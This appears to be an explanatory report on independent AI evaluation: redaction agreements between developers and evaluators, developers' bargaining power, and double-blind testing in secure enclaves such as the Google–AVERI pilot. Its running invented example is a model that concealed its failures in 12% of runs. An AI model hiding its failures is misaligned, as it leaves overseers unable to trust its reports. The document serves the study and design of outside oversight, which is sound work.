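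| Disclosed redaction on fixed grounds | The model concealed failures in 12% of runs; training records suggest later models may too; the developer removed a training method | What the method was, or whether another expert would agree about the cause |
| Notice only | Both rates, the probable cause and the grader's design, unless the evaluator chooses to leave something out | Very little, if the developer provided its records |

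Under full approval, the developer can block a report without refusing outright, by asking the evaluator to wait while it retrains the model and then objecting that the finding is out of date. The evaluator can reject a misleading compromise, but then the public gets no report.

Undisclosed redaction could mislead readers more than silence would. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model behaves a certain way in 12% of runs. The developer could remove that figure without breaking the agreement, because information about an unreleased model's behaviour is confidential. If the published report said only that the behaviour occurs "sometimes", readers might take that to mean one run in a thousand, and nothing in the text would show that the evaluator had a figure.

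With fixed grounds, the 12% stays in, since it reveals nothing about how to build the grader. The 2% is more debatable, because the developer could argue that the two rates, together with the dates of the checkpoints, would help a rival work out when the training changed and what the change did. The evaluator could reply that readers need the comparison to judge the claim about the cause. Publishing both rates without the dates would protect most of the secret and keep most of the evidence.

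Disclosed redaction also has a weakness, because a note that a training method was removed shows competitors where to look. If the note would reveal too much, the evaluator can instead give a general warning that something important is missing. Readers would learn less, but they would know to treat the explanation with caution.

Notice only would let the evaluator publish the most, but it gives the developer a strong reason not to share secrets, because the developer couldn't stop their publication. The developer would probably provide the finished model but not its training records. The evaluator could then publish the 12% rate, but wouldn't know about the grader and so couldn't warn that later models might have the same problem. Disclosed redaction would give readers the same rate and an informed warning, though they would have to take the warning partly on trust.

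Which report is more useful depends on the reader. A company deciding whether to use this model mainly needs the 12% figure, while a regulator thinking about the developer's next model would learn more from the warning. In either case, the developer should be able to add that it has since fixed the problem, and the evaluator should say whether it has verified the fix.

### Would developers agree?

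The most serious objection to the evaluators' letter is that developers may decline. If evaluators demand broad access and control of their findings, a developer that fears leaks can invite less demanding evaluators or none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

But a tester can control its findings without permission to publish every secret behind them. Anthropic accepted that distinction in its agreement with METR while it was competing hard with OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. The agreement shows that a leading developer can consider such terms commercially tolerable, though Anthropic already knew METR well and might not offer the same terms to an unfamiliar tester.

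The Frontier Model Forum's phrase "where appropriate" lets the developer decide whether an assessment is needed at all. There is a case for some discretion, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a minor update doesn't need the same scrutiny as a much more capable model. But a developer may be most likely to decide against outside assessment when it expects the worst results. Kokotajlo proposes requiring third-party evaluation by law and specifying how extensive it must be. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the developer will still control the redactions.

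### Testing a model without seeing it

Another option is to reduce what each side has to reveal. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because a developer that sees them can train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research as showing strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. The developer can see the questions if the evaluator uses the developer's ordinary service, but to run the model on its own computers, the evaluator needs the weights.

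In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the test prompts and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Both go into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In August 2026, Google, AVERI and several partners announced what they called the first such evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier-class" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a collection of safety tests by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before.

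Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code. They agree to work together.
2. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash, a fingerprint of all the software inside. If anyone has changed the software, the fingerprint won't match the expected one.
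4. If necessary, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form. It can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only permitted functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
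7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on beforehand.

AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. OpenMined, the nonprofit that developed PySyft, confirms in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

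This was a big advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data. But the pilot fell short of the full design in a way that AVERI knew about and accepted. The model relied on proprietary Google code that the team could not replace in the time available, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it.

Google was also both the developer and the cloud company. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break into it, or its software has a flaw. Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running, so an evaluator that didn't trust Google would still have had to trust it for part of the evidence. Using another company's cloud would help, and the 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's.

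Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort in the pilot. Based on Nvidia's earlier measurements, they estimated that encryption reduced computing speed by less than 5%. The pilot needed only one graphics chip, but the largest models need many, which would have to exchange encrypted data.

The method works best for a fixed set of questions whose answers an evaluator can grade afterwards. Trask and colleagues note that some other tests need direct access to the weights, such as those that read the model's internal signals or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. An enclave might eventually run some of these if the developer approved the code, but the pilot tested only prompts and answers. Tests that require an AI agent to use the open internet would also be difficult, because the enclave depends on blocking outside connections.

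An enclave also can't replace an investigation of the company, because an evaluator can't use one to interview an engineer, find out why a monitor failed, or check whether managers followed their own safety rules. Apollo has proposed assessing whole training runs, which would require training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. For the less sensitive parts of that work, MINT Research reports, Apollo suggests using machines that the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them. It also suggests that an evaluator could send its grading instructions to the developer to run on its own records. This would protect the developer's data, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the test properly.

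In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google presents the method as a way to build trust in AI benchmarks. But AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the partners published only the method, not the model's score, although the model had been on general release for more than a year. In the invented example, an enclave could have produced the 12% figure without revealing the model's weights or the evaluator's tasks, but the evaluator would still have needed a contract that allowed it to publish the figure.
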